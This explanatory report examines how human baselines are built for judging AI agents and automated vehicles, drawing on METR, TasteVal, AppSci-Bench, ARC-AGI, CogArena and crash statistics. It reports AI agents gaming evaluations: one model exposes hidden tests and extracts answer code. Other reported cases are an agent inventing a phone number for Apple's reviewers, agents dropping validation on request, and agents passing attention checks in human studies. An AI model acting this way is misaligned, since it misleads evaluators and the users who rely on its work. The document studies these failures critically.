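Kwa and colleagues compared maintainers with outside contractors on a handful of real issues from METR's own code. The maintainers fixed them 5 to 18 times faster. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. A harder one took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's fix still needed changes before it could be used. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times and were worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer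 two hours. Those times are the wrong baseline for a company whose experienced staff do the work now.

METR also leaves out people's failures when it calculates the length of a task, which is the geometric mean of the successful times only. On the two longer sets of tasks, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. If three people try a task, and one finishes in four hours while the other two are still stuck after eight, the task counts as four hours long. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this makes tasks look shorter than they are and so understates what agents can do, particularly on the long tasks that people often fail.

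They dropped the failures for two reasons. Estimating how people's chance of success changes with time would have taken far more attempts than they could collect, and many failures seemed to have causes that don't apply to a model. Some people lacked the expertise for the task. Others gave up, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted, and the pay scheme rewarded contractors for abandoning a hard task for one where they would probably earn more.

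When Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the people, including their failures, it came to about an hour and a half, although the contractors were paid for up to eight hours per task. The best model in the same paper, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of 110 minutes. If the human figure were used as a pass bar, an AI agent would already have matched skilled professionals in early 2025. Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low because of the pay scheme, and they are surely right. But a human pass bar has to include human failures somehow, as crash statistics do, and a baseline built only from successes leaves them out.

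The longest tasks often have no measured human time. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Only 5 of those 31 have measured human times, and the rest have estimates. GPT-5's horizon also rose from 138 to 214 minutes because of the new tasks, random variation and new testing software, although the model had not changed. The strongest agents' scores now depend mainly on the longest tasks, for which measured human times are scarcest.

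### One model with three horizons

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could not settle on a figure. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard software. On one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests it would be marked on. On another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

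| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The agent's behaviour is the same in every row, yet the highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. (OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says the review was meant to catch confidential material and did not change its conclusions.)

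Counting rule-breaking attempts as successes comes closest to measuring what the agent can achieve by any means. Counting them as failures measures what it achieves within the rules, but gives a score of zero both to an agent that gives up and to one that breaks into the marking system. Time horizons don't show this difference, which would matter a great deal to somebody deciding whether to give the agent access to a company's servers.

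METR has not published a clearer figure since. Metavert read the data file on 6 October 2026 and reported that the last logged update to METR's page was still the one from 8 May. That update added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

### Two direct contests

A time horizon uses human attempts to grade the difficulty of tasks. Two benchmarks from late 2026 put people and agents in direct competition, and the best model reportedly won in one.

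*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose and interpret experiments in AI research. The model describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries it out, so that programming skill does not affect the comparison. Each attempt at one of the eight tasks may use up to 40 hours on one powerful graphics processor within 120 hours of elapsed time. The 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, used the same coding agent under the same limits. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field first, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

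The score is a compute multiplier:

$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

The multiplier is the computing time the expert needed to reach a score $s$, divided by the time the model needed. Because two runs rarely end with the same score, $s$ is the lower of the two final scores. If the expert finishes with the lower score after 40 hours and the model reaches that score after 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average model run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

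At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This baseline is stricter than the average expert's performance, but how strict it is depends on how many experts took part. If the experts were drawn at random from their field, the best of three would on average be at the 75th percentile, and the best of nine at the 90th. Jaffe and Sherburn had an average of three experts per task. Recruiting three times as many would have raised the baseline without any change to the model, and the lower end of the interval is already close to 1.

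The scoring rules matter here too. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusal as missing data. This hardly affected the multiplier, which was 2.25 when they compared everyone on the other seven tasks, but a laboratory that needed the refused task done would have received no work on it. If a submission involved cheating, they discarded it and used the run's best clean one, whereas METR usually counts the whole attempt as a failure.

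Agents could also win without working as carefully as the experts. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, but on these tasks a quick, reliable score made up for the lack of checking. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance. The experts never attempted this harder version, so the comparison with them covers only the version with a score, which open-ended work seldom has.

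*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) sets a more ordinary job, building a working AI agent for a business. A simulated customer describes the job in general terms and gives details only when asked. The builder, human or AI, can explore a copy of the company's systems before handing over a finished agent, which is then tested on cases the builder has never seen. Two people attempted each of the seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours. They could use Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8. The AI builder they were compared with was also Opus 4.8, so the human baseline is a person working with the same model.

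| Agent to be built | Lower human score | Higher human score | AI builder, mean of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice checks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Customer call records | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Compliance review | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Slides | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline bookings | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Customer database questions | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer support | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
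| Mean of the seven | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

*The bottom row is calculated from the scores above it.*

With these scores, whether the AI builder passes depends on which human score is the pass bar. Averaged over the seven tasks, it scores above the lower human scores but below the higher ones and below the average of the two, which is 0.58. It beats the higher human score only on slides. With two people per task, nobody can tell whether the gap between them reflects a difference in skill or one person performing below their usual level.

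The comparison also uses only builds that produced a working agent. The benchmark's main measure is stricter, giving each test case the lowest score from three separate builds and scoring a build that doesn't work as zero on everything. Opus 4.8 gets 39.9% on that measure in its better setting. There is no matching human figure, because each person built each agent once.

The most revealing result is for bank customer support, where the better of the two people built an agent that scored 0.21 out of 1. An AI builder that matched this score would meet a human pass bar, even though no bank would let its customers use the agent it built. A reference this poor would not be acceptable under the French tram rules described earlier.

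### Difficulty and acceptability

Human times are still a good way to measure how hard a task is. A time horizon is a unit like horsepower, which engineers use to rate motors without implying that a motor can do every job a horse once did. It lets researchers compare a model that could barely choose the right file with one that writes software for hours, and see how fast the field is progressing. Agents can be measured this way without being required to meet a human standard. METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can automate jobs.

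To turn the unit into an acceptance criterion, someone would have to choose a success rate, show that the test tasks resemble the intended work, and weigh the harm caused by failures. METR's tasks were not designed for the last two. Kwa and colleagues note that a program can score every task, no other agents are involved, the environment is mostly static, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. A discharge agent that stops with an error message and one that sends a patient home with the wrong dose both count as zero in the curve, although the sum of harms from the first section would weight these failures very differently.

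Solutions that pass automated tests still need checking. In August 2025 METR looked at 18 real coding tasks and found that code which passed the tests often could not be used as it stood. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, mentions a similar result for SWE-bench, a well-known set of coding problems, where project maintainers would reject most of the solutions that pass. Automated tests usually don't check whether a program is documented, easy to maintain or consistent with the rest of the project. People can fail in the same way, as METR's contractor did on the harder bug, so both human and agent work need better evaluation.

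Companies that already use agents mostly rely on that kind of judgement. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production*. Among respondents whose systems were in real or pilot use, only 39% compared their agent with any non-agent alternative. That figure includes comparisons with older software, so the share who compared their agent with people can be no higher. Another 26% said that no meaningful baseline existed. One team's personnel agent had replaced a mixture of human procedures and software, so there was no single thing to measure it against.

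These teams relied on supervision instead. In the survey, 74% relied on people to check the agent's output, and 68% of the systems took no more than ten steps before a person stepped in. Some agents could only read data, or had to work in a sealed copy of the real system until their changes passed a check. The respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks, and practice may have changed since 2025, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, the survey describes organisations that accepted agents without a pass mark based on human performance, by limiting what the agents could do and making somebody responsible for the result.

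When these teams did compare agents with people, speed was the easiest thing to measure. Several told Pan and colleagues that even agents that took minutes to finish a task were about ten times faster than staff. That may be a good reason for a clinic short of staff to use an agent to prepare insurance requests, but the clinic still needs a separate reason to believe that the requests are correct.

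### Long tasks in the real world

One response to the limits of benchmarks is to give an agent a real job and watch closely. Kapoor and colleagues call this an open-world evaluation. They give it five loose features: the setting is real, there are very few tasks, each task would take a person days or weeks, people may step in when the agent gets stuck, and evaluators read the agent's logs in detail instead of relying on a single score.

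In the first evaluation of the CRUX project, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, complete Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that went on building and submitting the app, and the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied.

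The agent could not find login details that the researchers had given it earlier, and needed help. It also needed a phone number for Apple's reviewers and invented one instead of asking, which the researchers discovered only when they later read the logs. The app passed Apple's review, which is meant to judge apps made by human developers, with the invented number and a sound switch that did not work. A check designed for people may depend on assumptions about them, such as that a developer will give a working phone number.

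Researchers could fairly easily add a human comparison to the app test by having ten developers build and submit a similar app, then comparing the developers' time, cost and need for help to the agent's. This would give some indication of ordinary performance but very little evidence about rare misconduct. If none of the ten invented a phone number, the true rate among developers could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If only two people were tested, as in AppSci-Bench, and neither invented one, the rate could be as high as 78%.

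Longer tasks make the comparison more expensive and harder to interpret. TasteVal's experts already cost over $9,000 per run, for tasks that lasted at most five days. Kapoor and colleagues warn that one or two runs cannot rank agents, because the same agent may vary more between runs than two agents differ from each other, and people vary as well. When researchers help an agent, it is hard to say how much of the result is due to the agent. Conditions also change over time, so an agent that starts a month after the first person may find hints online that the person did not have.

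Kapoor and colleagues want to know the most an agent can do under favourable conditions, so that institutions get early warning. They told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it. Removing obstacles by hand is sensible for early warning, but someone deciding whether to release an agent needs to know how it behaves when nobody removes them.

Reading the logs is useful for both purposes, and it can settle some questions without a human baseline. Kapoor and colleagues describe a small office shop that Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let a Claude agent run. In a later phase, journalists from the *Wall Street Journal* talked the agent into giving away everything in the shop. A shop owner could judge this unacceptable without first measuring how human shopkeepers perform. But the logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a short word),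 so nobody can read them all, and problems may remain even when the readers report none.

### The conscientious professional

The agent that invented a phone number could instead be judged against what a conscientious person would have done in its place. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, suggests asking what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in Claude's position, and then adjusting for the ways Claude differs from that person. Its examples include doing careful work even if nobody will check it, and staying within what one has been asked and authorised to do.

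This is a human standard described in words, like the "careful and competent" driver in British law. It avoids several of the problems above because it doesn't fall when the available people are tired, badly paid or new to the job. It also covers restraint, which a score for completed tasks leaves out. The adjustment for differences also matters, because a professional usually knows who is giving the instructions, while Claude often cannot verify this, and because a mistake by one copy of a model is likely to recur in the others. However, the constitution describes an aim for training and does not set a level that a model must reach before release.

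Srivastava and colleagues tested conduct of this kind in AppSci-Bench by having the simulated customer act impatient, doubt the AI builders without reason or ask them to cut a corner. They planned 40 such tests and could score 24. The agents mostly held firm against open pushback, but they gave in every time the customer asked them to drop validation, and each of the seven tasks produced at least one violation. A conscientious professional would presumably have objected, but this is a judgement about the ideal, because Srivastava and colleagues report no human results under the same pressure. In ordinary conditions, the human builders drew out 83% of the customer's unstated requirements, compared with 65% for the best model.

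None of these studies reports how often people refrained from doing something forbidden, such as exceeding their permissions, when it would have helped them finish. METR comes closest to having the data. It recorded its contractors' screens and voices to prevent cheating, and removed attempts in which they had used banned AI tools. Removing these attempts is right for measuring difficulty, since a time achieved with banned help is weak evidence of how hard the task is. But it also leaves human cheating out of the baseline, even though cheating counts against an agent.

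METR could answer the question by coding the recordings for forbidden steps, as it has already coded 50 of them for how people spent their time. It would have to include the attempts it removed. If reviewers found no violations in any of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks, the human violation rate would probably be below about 0.5%, assuming the attempts were independent. That figure would describe people who knew they were being recorded, and they may well have been more careful than they are in their normal work.

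## How impaired and atypical people shift a human baseline

A human baseline depends on the state of the people measured and on who they were. Impaired people perform worse than they normally would because of a temporary state, such as drink, distraction, or a nurse's fatigue at the end of a double shift. Atypical people perform better or worse than the group the baseline is supposed to represent, as a puzzle champion would in a sample of ordinary adults. Researchers can correct for impairment if they record people's state, but atypical people are a sampling problem.

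### The arithmetic of impairment

Suppose sober drivers crash at a rate $r$ per mile, impaired drivers crash $k$ times as often, and impaired drivers cover a share $q$ of all miles. The average rate is then

$$\bar r = r\,(1 - q + qk)$$

If $q$ is 2% and $k$ is 10, the average is $1.18\,r$. A system that matches the average human driver therefore crashes 18% more often than a sober driver.

The average exceeds the sober rate by a fraction $q(k-1)$, so a mild impairment can raise the average more than a severe one if it is common enough. An impairment that only doubles the risk but affects half of all miles raises the average by 50%. The same formula applies to the human baseline for the hospital discharge agent. If exhausted staff handle 10% of discharges and make three times as many medication errors per discharge, the hospital's audited error rate will be 20% above that of rested staff.

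### Sober, rested and attentive drivers

Official crash records cannot supply both $q$ and $k$. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, explains that US crash records include blood alcohol but are unreliable on fatigue and distraction. They also omit the miles people drove drunk or distracted without crashing, which are needed to calculate a rate.

Goodall used a study that put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 drivers and recorded about 30 million miles of driving by the time it ended in 2015. Analysts coded the driver's state in 905 crashes and in 19,732 short samples of ordinary driving. The samples show the share of driving done in each state, and comparing them with the crashes gives the crash risk for that state.

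| Driving | Crashes per 100 million miles | Compared with all driving |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2,020 | |
| Sober | 2,010 | 0.5% lower |
| Rested | 2,007 | 0.6% lower |
| Cautious | 1,479 | 27% lower |
| Attentive | 1,350 | 33% lower |
| Sober, rested, attentive and cautious ("model driving") | 1,347 | 33% lower |
| With a child in the rear seat | 673 | 67% lower |

Only 18.7% of the sampled driving qualified as model driving. Its lower crash rate comes almost entirely from attention. Drivers were distracted in 52% of the samples and crashed about twice as often when distracted, which implies an average crash rate about 1.5 times the attentive rate.

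Drunk driving hardly changes the study's figures, but it probably plays a larger part in severe crashes. The study counted every low-speed bump, and its crash rate is more than nine times the police-reported one. If impaired drivers cover a share $q$ of miles and have a share $s$ of the crashes, the average crash rate is $(1-q)/(1-s)$ times the sober rate. For example, if they covered 2% of miles and had 30% of fatal crashes (invented figures), the average fatal crash rate would be 1.4 times the sober rate. Goodall applies his one-third reduction to injuries and deaths as well, but he measured it on crashes of every severity, and the true reduction for deaths could be quite different. People who agree to have cameras in their cars may also drive drunk less often than other drivers.

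Lowering the human baseline by a third is enough to fail a system that is only slightly better than average, but it is a small change compared with Waymo's results. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 0.18 times the human average. If Goodall's reduction holds for injury crashes, Waymo's rate would be about 0.27 times that of model drivers. Impaired driving alone cannot explain why Waymo's rate is so far below the human average.

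### Removing crashes without removing miles

A baseline crash rate for sober drivers should exclude drunk drivers' miles as well as their crashes. Removing only the crashes makes sober drivers look safer than they are, because the remaining crashes are still divided by everyone's mileage.

In an invented example, people drive 1 billion miles, 20 million of them drunk. Sober drivers crash once per million miles and drunk drivers ten times as often, so 980 sober drivers and 200 drunk drivers crash. Of those 980 sober drivers, 100 crash because a drunk driver hits them.

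| What the analyst counts | Crashed vehicles | Million miles | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,180 | 1,000 | 1.18 |
| Sober drivers, over sober miles | 980 | 980 | 1.00 |
| Sober drivers, over all miles | 980 | 1,000 | 0.98 |
| Only crashes with no drunk driver, over all miles | 880 | 1,000 | 0.88 |

The second row is correct. The last row also wrongly removes crashes in which a drunk driver hit a sober one. Those crashes belong in the baseline because drunk drivers will sometimes hit automated cars too. A company held to 0.88 would have to beat a standard that no sober driver on those roads achieves.

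Deleting a group's crashes from a baseline but keeping its miles makes the crash rate too low, and the error grows with the group's share of miles. In Goodall's data, doing this for distracted drivers would give about 640 crashes per 100 million miles, less than half the correct figure of 1,350.

People make a similar mistake when they take NHTSA's estimate that driver error contributes to 94% of crashes to mean that automation could prevent nearly all of them. The estimate leaves out the miles on which people made the same errors without crashing, and the new errors that a computer may make. Goodall adds that other drivers would still hit automated cars, so a 94% reduction would require an end to human driving. The engineer Philip Koopman told a congressional hearing that the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board had refuted the claim (*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*,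 2023).

### Unusually safe drivers

In the last row of Goodall's table, drivers with a child in the back crashed half as often as model drivers, so model driving is not the best that people manage. The drivers with children may have been more careful, or they may have made more of their trips by day and on quiet streets. The crash rates are consistent with either explanation.

A regulator who wanted to use unusually safe drivers as the baseline would struggle to identify them. Goodall notes that the camera study recorded 1,148 crashes among 3,546 participants. Even if no one crashed twice, about 68% of the drivers had no crashes, so the regulator could not tell which of them were in the safest 1%. An automated car required to match that 1% might never be allowed to crash. Percentiles work much better for test scores, where most people get some questions right and some wrong.

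Professional drivers are easier to identify, and Goodall suggests buses as a comparison because their drivers have special training and licences. But bus routes are concentrated in dense cities, and buses average 11 miles per hour while cars average 28. Buses crash almost twice as often as cars per mile (408 times per 100 million miles against 214), but about a fifth less often per hour. Choosing better-trained people for a baseline can therefore change the task as well as the people, and the result may depend on whether the analyst divides crashes by miles or by hours.

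### Five human scores on one puzzle test

ARC-AGI is a series of tests from the ARC Prize Foundation. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) tested candidate puzzles for the second version on 407 people. Participants came for 90-minute sessions and received $115 to $150, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved.

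The study gives at least five figures for how well people do, compared here with a hypothetical agent that solves 70% of the puzzles.

| Measure of human performance | Human score | Agent at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Average human score, as Epoch AI gives it | 60% | Above |
| All attempts, including at puzzles later dropped | 62% | Above |
| All attempts at the puzzles kept | 66% | Above |
| Success rate per puzzle kept, then averaged | 75% | Below |
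| Puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% | Below |

The research organisation Epoch AI reports the 60% figure in its description of the benchmark, and the other four figures come from Chollet and colleagues. The 66% and 75% figures presumably differ because harder puzzles received more attempts, which gives those puzzles more weight when all attempts are pooled than when each puzzle counts equally.

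The 100% needs the most care, because no single person achieved it. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a summary of the study, nine or ten people on average tried each puzzle. Suppose nine people each have an independent 60% chance of solving it. The probability that at least two succeed is

$$1 - 0.4^9 - 9 \times 0.6 \times 0.4^8 \approx 0.996$$

A group of people who each fail 40% of the time would meet the two-solver rule on almost every puzzle. Chollet and colleagues dropped every candidate puzzle that fewer than two people solved, which guaranteed the human score of 100%. A puzzle that only 30% of people could solve would still have had an 80% chance of being kept.

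Real puzzles differ in difficulty, so the calculation is only a rough model. If each person had a 60% chance of solving every puzzle, only about five of the 1,417 candidates would have failed the rule. But so many very hard puzzles were left over that ARC Prize suggested they might be the basis for a harder benchmark.

Comparing the agent with the panel is fair only if the agent also gets several tries. A laboratory could run it nine times on each puzzle and count the puzzles it solved at least twice. An agent that always solves the same 70% of puzzles would still score 70%, while one with a 70% chance on every puzzle would score almost 100%. A company that will run the agent once per job should compare its single-run score with the scores of individual people.

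### The median solver in ARC-AGI-3

The third version of the test replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions, so players have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), about ten members of the public try each game once, and the ARC Prize Foundation keeps the game only if at least two of them finish every level.

For each level, the foundation ranks everyone who completed it by number of actions and uses the median player's count as the human reference. If an even number of people completed the level, it uses the count of the slower of the two middle players. If the reference player needed $h$ actions and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score for the level is $(h/a)^2$, with a cap on the credit for needing fewer actions than the reference player. An agent that takes 100 actions where the reference player took 10 scores 1%.

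The foundation originally based its baseline on the second-best player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says this changed because, on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to finish in the fewest possible actions, so the old baseline partly reflected luck. Together with a looser cap, the change raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

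The people who failed have more influence on the result because they are left out of $h$, just as METR leaves failed attempts out of its task lengths. In the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores, people finished 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. Two of 14 players finished one game, and all ten finished another. An agent that completed every level at the median solver's pace would score 100%, but it would be far ahead of the median player, who often didn't finish. The claim that people can solve every game is true of the panel but misleading about how an individual player is likely to do.

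### What people can do and what they did

Psychologists distinguish competence, what a person is able to do, from performance, what the person did on the day. A panel's combined results come closer to measuring competence. In *H-ARC* (2024), a study of the first ARC test, ten people recruited online tried each puzzle, with three attempts each. 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person, and over 90% by at least three. *H-ARC* concludes that human intelligence can in principle solve all of them, and that the 98.8% figure would probably rise with more people or attempts.

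They are probably right, but a baseline that rises with the size of the panel has no natural stopping point. If one person in 20 can solve a puzzle, a panel of ten has a 40% chance of including someone who can, and a panel of 100 has a 99% chance. Burnell and colleagues describe a related problem in their proposal for measuring AI. They considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

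Individual scores can understate people's ability, because people also fail for unrelated reasons. Chollet and colleagues counted any view of a puzzle longer than five seconds as an attempt, so someone who looked at a hard puzzle for ten seconds and moved on was counted as failing it. The pay encouraged people to skip hard puzzles, since an easier one earned the same $5. In ARC-AGI-3, three of the ten people who tried one game completed no levels, although the first level of every game is meant to be easy. They may have misunderstood the controls or lost interest.

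Practice and fatigue also affect the result. ARC Prize lets each person play a game only once, which suits a test of how people handle something new but not a baseline of nurses, who have handled thousands of discharges. METR's maintainers fixed familiar code far faster than contractors did, which shows how much experience can matter. Chollet and colleagues randomised the puzzles so that tiredness wouldn't make the later ones look harder, but it could still lower everyone's average. ARC Prize says its survey also asked people about their cognitive state at the time, the kind of information needed to correct for fatigue.

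A panel result is good evidence that a test is fair, because it rules out puzzles that nobody can solve. People's actual performance is usually a better guide for deciding whether to accept an agent. Patients receive the care that staff actually give, including on bad days, so a hospital would learn little about its care from knowing that at least two of its ten nurses could have spotted each error.

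### Whom to sample

Burnell and colleagues sample only adults with at least an upper secondary education because real-world work requires knowledge and abilities that people develop fully only in adulthood, usually with the help of formal education. They expect a system to do well in many real-world settings if it scores above the sample's median on all ten cognitive faculties they list.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, use the whole world's population instead. If a share $p$ of all people would succeed at a task, its difficulty is

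$$L = -\log_B p$$

With $B = 10$, a task that one person in ten can do is at level 1, and a task that one in a hundred can do is at level 2. Romero and colleagues found that $B$ should differ between abilities, because a step up the scale cuts the success rate much more for some abilities than for others.

They acknowledge that a sample of all ages and health conditions includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, which may make "human level" easier for AI to reach than a sample of healthy, educated people would. The impairment formula applies here too, with success in place of risk. If 60% of educated adults can do a task, and a fifth of the wider population cannot do it at all while the rest match those adults, the average falls to 48%. An agent that succeeds 50% of the time would then pass the world baseline but fail the educated-adult baseline that Burnell and colleagues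 propose.

Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity on these tasks, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate $p$ from the results of narrower groups. To check the method, they gave the models one subgroup's results and had them predict those of the full sample. On a set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the subgroup's unadjusted results. On international school tests, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The predictions there correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted results, so on this measure the models seem to have made the estimates worse. The check also tested predictions only for the full sample of test-takers, not for all of humanity.

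Romero and colleagues use the world population to define a unit of measurement, as METR does with human working times, and can then place any group of people on the scale. Including babies in the sample matters little for that purpose, but it would matter a great deal if someone used the world average as a pass mark.

Most acceptance decisions call for a comparison with people qualified to do the job, so neither population is right for them. For more general tasks, background may be a poor guide to who is atypical. Chollet and colleagues found that people differed widely in speed and accuracy, but found no clear relationship between performance and occupation, technical experience or self-rated mathematical ability. Two samples with the same mix of occupations could still perform differently by chance, especially with only ten people per puzzle.

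### Baselines borrowed from other experiments

Recruiting people is expensive, so researchers sometimes take the human results from earlier studies. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ten psychology experiments as web pages and had AI agents complete them in a browser. The tasks include remembering pictures, spotting phishing emails and judging which way a cloud of dots is moving.

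CogArena scores accuracy as $\Phi((x-\mu)/\sigma)$, where $x$ is the agent's result, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for people, and $\Phi$ converts the difference into a percentile of a normal distribution. A score of 0.5 means that the agent matched the average participant. Of the 31 accuracy baselines, 24 come from data that the original studies released. No people have completed CogArena's versions of the experiments, so a difference between agents and people may partly reflect changes in the experiments. CogArena also switched off the response deadlines for the agents, which took up to about twelve times as long as people. The paper makes no claim about how agents compare with people on CogArena itself, and it lists collecting human data on its own site as the first priority for the next release.

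Scores of this kind are also sensitive to a few careless participants, who lower $\mu$ and increase $\sigma$. Suppose attentive people average 90% with a standard deviation of 5 points. An agent at 80% is two standard deviations below them and scores 0.02. If a tenth of the sample instead clicks at random and averages 50%, the mean falls to 86%, the standard deviation rises to 13 points, and the same agent scores 0.32. Only about 12% of that sample did worse than the agent, but the formula gives a higher figure because it assumes a normal distribution, which the results no longer follow.

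Some of the careless participants may now be AI agents. Fernandez and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents signed up for online studies, passed the attention checks and evaded current detection methods. They did not measure how often this happens, so existing baselines cannot be corrected for it. Testing an AI agent against a contaminated baseline would partly compare AI with AI. In every session where the researchers could test it, agents preferred to save more lives in moral dilemmas, as people do, so checking for that preference would not expose them. Slow responses may be a better clue. Supervised sessions in a testing centre, like ARC Prize's, avoid most of the problem but cost more per person.

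CogArena also separates human patterns that go with good performance, which Fernandez and colleagues call capacities, from biases and preferences that do not. The four inexpensive models they tested showed the capacities in 31% of testable cases and the biases and preferences in 66%. Overall resemblance to people would therefore be a poor acceptance criterion, because an agent can resemble people most in ways that don't affect how well it does the job.

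### Whether to count impaired people

The case for keeping impaired people in the baseline is that the system replaces them too. If a robotaxi takes home someone who would otherwise have driven drunk, the relevant comparison for that trip is a drunk driver. Leaving such trips out would understate the harm the robotaxi prevents and could block a system that would have reduced injuries.

This argument requires knowing the impaired share of the trips the robotaxi replaces, which may be very different from the impaired share of all driving. If a tenth of the replaced miles would have been driven drunk, at ten times the sober risk $r$, the average risk across all the replaced miles is $1.9\,r$. If the robotaxi mostly replaces sober taxi drivers, the average is close to $r$. A citywide average could therefore overstate or understate the risk on the replaced trips.

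The case for leaving impaired people out of the baseline is that nobody would license them in that state. Goodall calls it irresponsible to introduce an automated vehicle with the crash rate of a driver who occasionally breaks the law, and notes that passengers don't expect bus and taxi drivers to be drunk or distracted. Koopman wants the law to give a computer driver the same duty of care as a human driver in any situation, and a human driver cannot defend a crash on the grounds that drunk drivers crash more often.

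Impaired driving can also be reduced without automated cars. Goodall mentions alcohol detection, which could restrict drunk driving but is not mandatory in new vehicles. If a government required it and this ended drunk driving, the human average in the first example would fall from $1.18\,r$ to $r$, or lower because drunk drivers would no longer hit sober ones. A system accepted at the old average would then be at least 18% worse than human drivers. Defenders of the average can answer that governments have had this option for years and mostly haven't used it, so the people injured in the meantime should count.

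The two baselines suit different decisions. An estimate of how many injuries a fleet will prevent has to include impaired drivers and the miles they would have driven. A regulator deciding whether a system drives well enough to hold a licence should leave them out, because otherwise the standard becomes easier to meet whenever more people drive drunk. The choice changes the verdict only for a system whose crash rate lies between the sober rate and the average. That range is 18% wide in the drink example and about 50% for distraction in Goodall's data. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is well below both baselines, so the choice makes little difference for that fleet. It could change the verdict on a new system predicted to do 10% better than the average driver.

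## The careful and competent driver in law and in simulation

Lawmakers have decided that automated cars should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, a standard that drunk or distracted drivers would not meet. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted this requirement on 24 June 2026 in two sets of rules for cars that do all of the driving, at least under some conditions. British law uses nearly the same words. This standard doesn't specify a failure rate, so someone has to turn it into a test.

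### What the UN adopted

UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before anyone may sell it, such as the EU's members, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Each country in that group decides whether to turn it into national law, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

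The British government's consultation, *Automated vehicles*, quotes the draft of Regulation 185, which requires the driving system, "as a general concept", to deliver safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) shortened this to a "competent human driver". Omitting "careful" matters because the British consultation includes among average drivers people who have the skills to be competent but are not always careful.

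UN News expected Regulation 185 to take effect about a month after the June vote, but it is still listed as a draft in a notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026). Governments have six months from that date to object, and the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying treaty do so.

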